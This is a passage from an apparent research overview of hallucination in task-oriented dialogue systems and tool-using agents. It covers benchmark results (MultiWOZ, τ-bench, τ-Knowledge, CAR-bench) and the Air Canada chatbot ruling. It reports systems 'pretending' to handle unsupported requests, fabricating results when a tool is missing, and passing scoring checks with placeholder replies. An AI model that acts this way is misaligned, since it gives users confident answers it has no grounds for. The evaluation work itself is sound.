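| Alpaca-LoRA, 7 billion parameters | 6% | 6% | 41% |
| Best specially trained systems | 60% | 82% | – |

Misread requests accounted for many failures, since supplying correct belief states raised every model's success rate by at least 23 percentage points. Even with correct belief states, ChatGPT failed in almost a third of the dialogues.

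Hudeček and Dušek then read about 20 failed dialogues from each model. In roughly 10% to 20% of them, the model's reply had no basis in its input, such as when it offered places that weren't in the database. That is two to four dialogues per model, all of them failures, so it doesn't show how often users would see such a reply. The models also tended to repeat their earlier replies. In over half of their failed dialogues, GPT-NeoXT and OPT-IML wrote more than the prompt asked for, sometimes including the user's next turns.

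ChatGPT did better with people than in the automatic test. Six annotators held 25 conversations with it, and 76% succeeded, with about one clarification or correction in each. Unlike a recorded user, a real user can correct errors in the belief state.

Pan and colleagues counted ChatGPT's errors at each stage on 500 MultiWOZ samples, using a majority vote of three human labels. They found hallucinations in 6.0% of domain choices, 17.0% of belief states, 28.8% of system actions and 17.6% of replies. In one sample, a user asked about a museum called Kettle's Yard, and ChatGPT recorded the museum's name as the area. In another, the query correctly found no Middle Eastern restaurant in the user's price range and area, but ChatGPT chose to recommend one anyway. These rates are outdated for the strongest models, but they show that giving a model correct data doesn't by itself ensure that its output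 matches the data.

### A real hotel with free parking it doesn't have

*Using Textual Interface to Align External Knowledge* (Wu, Alnuhait and colleagues, 2023) gives a constructed example of a placeholder system making a false claim about a real place. The network writes a delexicalised reply that mentions free parking, and the program then fills in "Hotel A", which has none. Both components worked as designed, but the network wrote the description without knowing which hotel the program would choose.

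Their remedy is to give the network the search results as text before it writes. At each step, their system chooses to search, book or chat. A search updates a page listing the user's conditions and the matching places, and the network writes its reply with that page as input. It therefore names a real hotel, much as a tool-using model does.

To train this system, the researchers had to work out which place each dialogue was about. They couldn't do this consistently for 23% of the MultiWOZ dialogues, so they left those out.

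One worker then held 21 conversations with each system. A conversation counted as successful only if the system met the user's goal without contradicting the database. The new system succeeded in 19 and the best placeholder system in 10. The test was small and relied on one person's judgement, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

The standard scores would not have revealed this problem. When the researchers submitted the same string of six placeholders (for a name, phone number, address and so on) as the reply to every turn, it reached a Success rate of 88.9, compared with 80.3 for the best of four real end-to-end systems.

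### Requests the database can't answer

Both kinds of system are built on the assumption that the user asks for something the database contains. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation*, point out that the datasets are built on the same assumption, because the workers who played users received goals that the system could meet. They recruited 20 people at a technology company to talk to GALAXY, one of the best MultiWOZ systems at the time. Half had ordinary goals, and the other half's goals included one or two realistic requests that the system could not handle, such as finding a restaurant that accepts dogs.

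The 99 conversations contained these errors, as a share of turns:

| Error | Ordinary goals | Goals with unsupported requests |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant reply | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| Contradiction of an earlier reply | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Unnecessary repetition | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| Poor fluency | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Pretending | 2.4% | 23.6% |

The researchers call a reply "pretending" when it claims to handle a request the system cannot handle, or answers a question it cannot check. When a participant asked whether the restaurant Wagamama was pet-friendly, GALAXY replied "Yes it is" and offered to book a table. Conversations averaged 10.5 turns, and participants with unsupported requests received about two and a half such replies per conversation. Participants with ordinary goals received about one every five conversations.

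When the system pretends, it gives an answer it has no grounds for. This differs slightly from inventing an entity, because Wagamama is real and the answer might be true. Here too, the training dialogues contain few examples of a speaker saying they don't know.

The system repeated whole questions more than single words. In one reply, it announced a booking for Tuesday and then asked what day the user would like to dine. Participants complained about such repetition, but none complained about pretending. The feedback form had no checkbox for pretending, only a space for other comments. Participants also could not find out whether Wagamama accepts dogs.

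Kim and colleagues gave some of the same turns to GPT-4 Turbo. It avoided most of the other errors but also made unsupported claims about pets. They attribute this partly to overconfidence and partly to the fixed list of actions that designers give such systems, which leaves little room for unexpected requests.

### How tool-using agents score in 2026

The best-known test of tool-using customer-service agents is *τ-bench* (2024), in which a language model plays the customer. The paper concluded that the agents of 2024 were too inconsistent and too poor at following rules for real use. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a conversation passes the original version of the test only if the final database is identical to the expected one and the agent's replies contain certain strings, such as a price.

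This method catches a wrong booking however the agent describes it, but it is much weaker at catching false statements. An agent that made the right changes and gave the required price could still pass after promising a refund that the airline doesn't offer.

Yano and colleagues ran 2026 models on the latest English version and their Japanese one. These are the English results, in percent, after they corrected a scoring fault:

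| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7 | 88.9 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.7 | 50.9 | 52.0 |

The fault mattered most for small models. The benchmark had excluded conversations that kept ending in an empty reply or a malformed tool call. This raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on airline tasks from 28.7% to 93.3%. About a tenth of the airline and retail tasks also had no fair solution. In some of these, the customer has several payment cards and the instructions don't say which to use, so the agent has to guess. On the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1%.

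On the Japanese version, Claude Fable 5 had the highest overall score of the models tested, with 90.7% on airline tasks, 84.5% on retail and 99.4% on telecom. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the cause of each failure. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, 85 of 834 conversations failed. The agent caused 34 of these failures, the simulated customer caused 43 and the evaluation caused eight. With Qwen3.5-397B, the agent caused 60 of 89 failures. The two agents therefore caused failures in about 4% and 7% of conversations, much less often than their scores suggest.

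*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) classifies 11 failures of the smaller GPT-5-mini on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In four, the agent never tried the right repair. In one it got stuck in a repetitive loop, and in another it transferred the customer too soon. Eleven cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the loop shows that repetition still occurs when each sentence is fluent.

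Agents do worse when the facts are in documents instead of table rows. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a fictional bank with 698 documents about its products and procedures. A task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average, and the agent has to find some of the tools in the documents. GPT-5.2 completed the most tasks, 25.5%. When the prompt included the necessary documents, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 39.7%, so finding the right text was only part of the difficulty.

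They used language models to group the failures by cause:

- In about 23%, the agent searched badly or made an unjustified assumption. Asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents considered only credit cards.
- In about 14.5%, it missed how products interact, for example by recommending a card that raises a savings rate when a different savings account paid more.
- In about 5%, it did things in the wrong order. The bank rejects credit-limit increases while a dispute is open, but agents opened the dispute first because the customer had mentioned it first.
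- In about 4%, it believed the customer without checking. One customer said the bank had approved all their disputes, and many agents paid the credits although the system showed a dispute still under review.

In the last group of errors, the agent correctly understands what the customer said, but the customer is wrong. Copying from the conversation prevents misread dates, but it would make this error more likely.

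Scores on these tasks have risen quickly. On its *tau knowledge* page, Sierra, the benchmark's developer, later put the room for improvement at about 63 percentage points, which implies a best score of about 37%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, twice the best result in the original study.

### When the tool is missing

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests directly for pretending, using a simulated in-car assistant with 58 tools. In 90 of the tasks, it removes something the agent needs, which may be a whole tool, one of its parameters, or part of a result. If a driver wants a route to Paris and the route search returns "unknown", the agent passes only by admitting that it can't find one. Another 50 tasks are ambiguous, and the agent has to work out what the driver means, from stored preferences if possible and otherwise by asking.

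Each task runs three times, and the main score counts only tasks that the agent passes every time. CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard* gives these results for the organizers' own runs:

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Something missing | Ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 57% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 41% | 22% |
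| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 31% | 22% |

The model that was best at completing tasks was not the best at admitting when it couldn't complete one. Kirmayr and colleagues describe a conflict between satisfying the driver and following the rules, which leads models to act too early or fabricate a result. A model can get a zero on a task without failing all three runs, so a score of 48% doesn't mean that it pretended in the other 52% of conversations.

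Newer models still vary from run to run. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, found that GPT-5.5 passed 75.6% of single runs, averaged over the three kinds of task. It passed 59.9% of tasks all three times and 87.7% at least once, so the outcome changed between identical attempts for 27.8% of tasks. If every task had a 75.6% chance of passing, the model would pass 43% all three times and 98.5% at least once. The model could therefore do some tasks reliably and others not at all.

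The researchers improved this without retraining the model. A second model compared successful and failed conversations and wrote instructions, such as when to admit that a capability is missing, which the agent consulted at every turn. The share of tasks passed all three times rose to 94.5%, but this overstates the method's performance because the instructions came from the same tasks. On a hidden set, the method with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70%, compared with about 50% for the baseline. Written instructions can evidently reduce pretending and premature action, but three in ten of the hidden tasks still failed at least once.

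### An airline's chatbot and a false refund rule

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

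In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), decided by British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on a page linked in the chatbot's reply. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, rejected both arguments. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

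Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt reasonable care but did not take it, and Moffatt reasonably relied on the misleading information it gave. The damages were $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the $979.48 that the reduced fares would have cost. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

The decision establishes that the chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's policy page. The airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the false rule could equally have come from a language model or from an old answer written by an employee.

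Stating a false refund rule is a different error from misreading a record. If the chatbot had told Moffatt the wrong departure time, it would have misreported one passenger's booking, and a program could have caught the error by comparing the reply with that booking. A false refund rule can mislead every customer who asks the same question, and no passenger's record contradicts it, even if every name, date and fare in the airline's database is correct. To catch the mistake, a check would have had to compare the reply with the policy page and recognize that "have already travelled" in the reply described a case the policy excluded.
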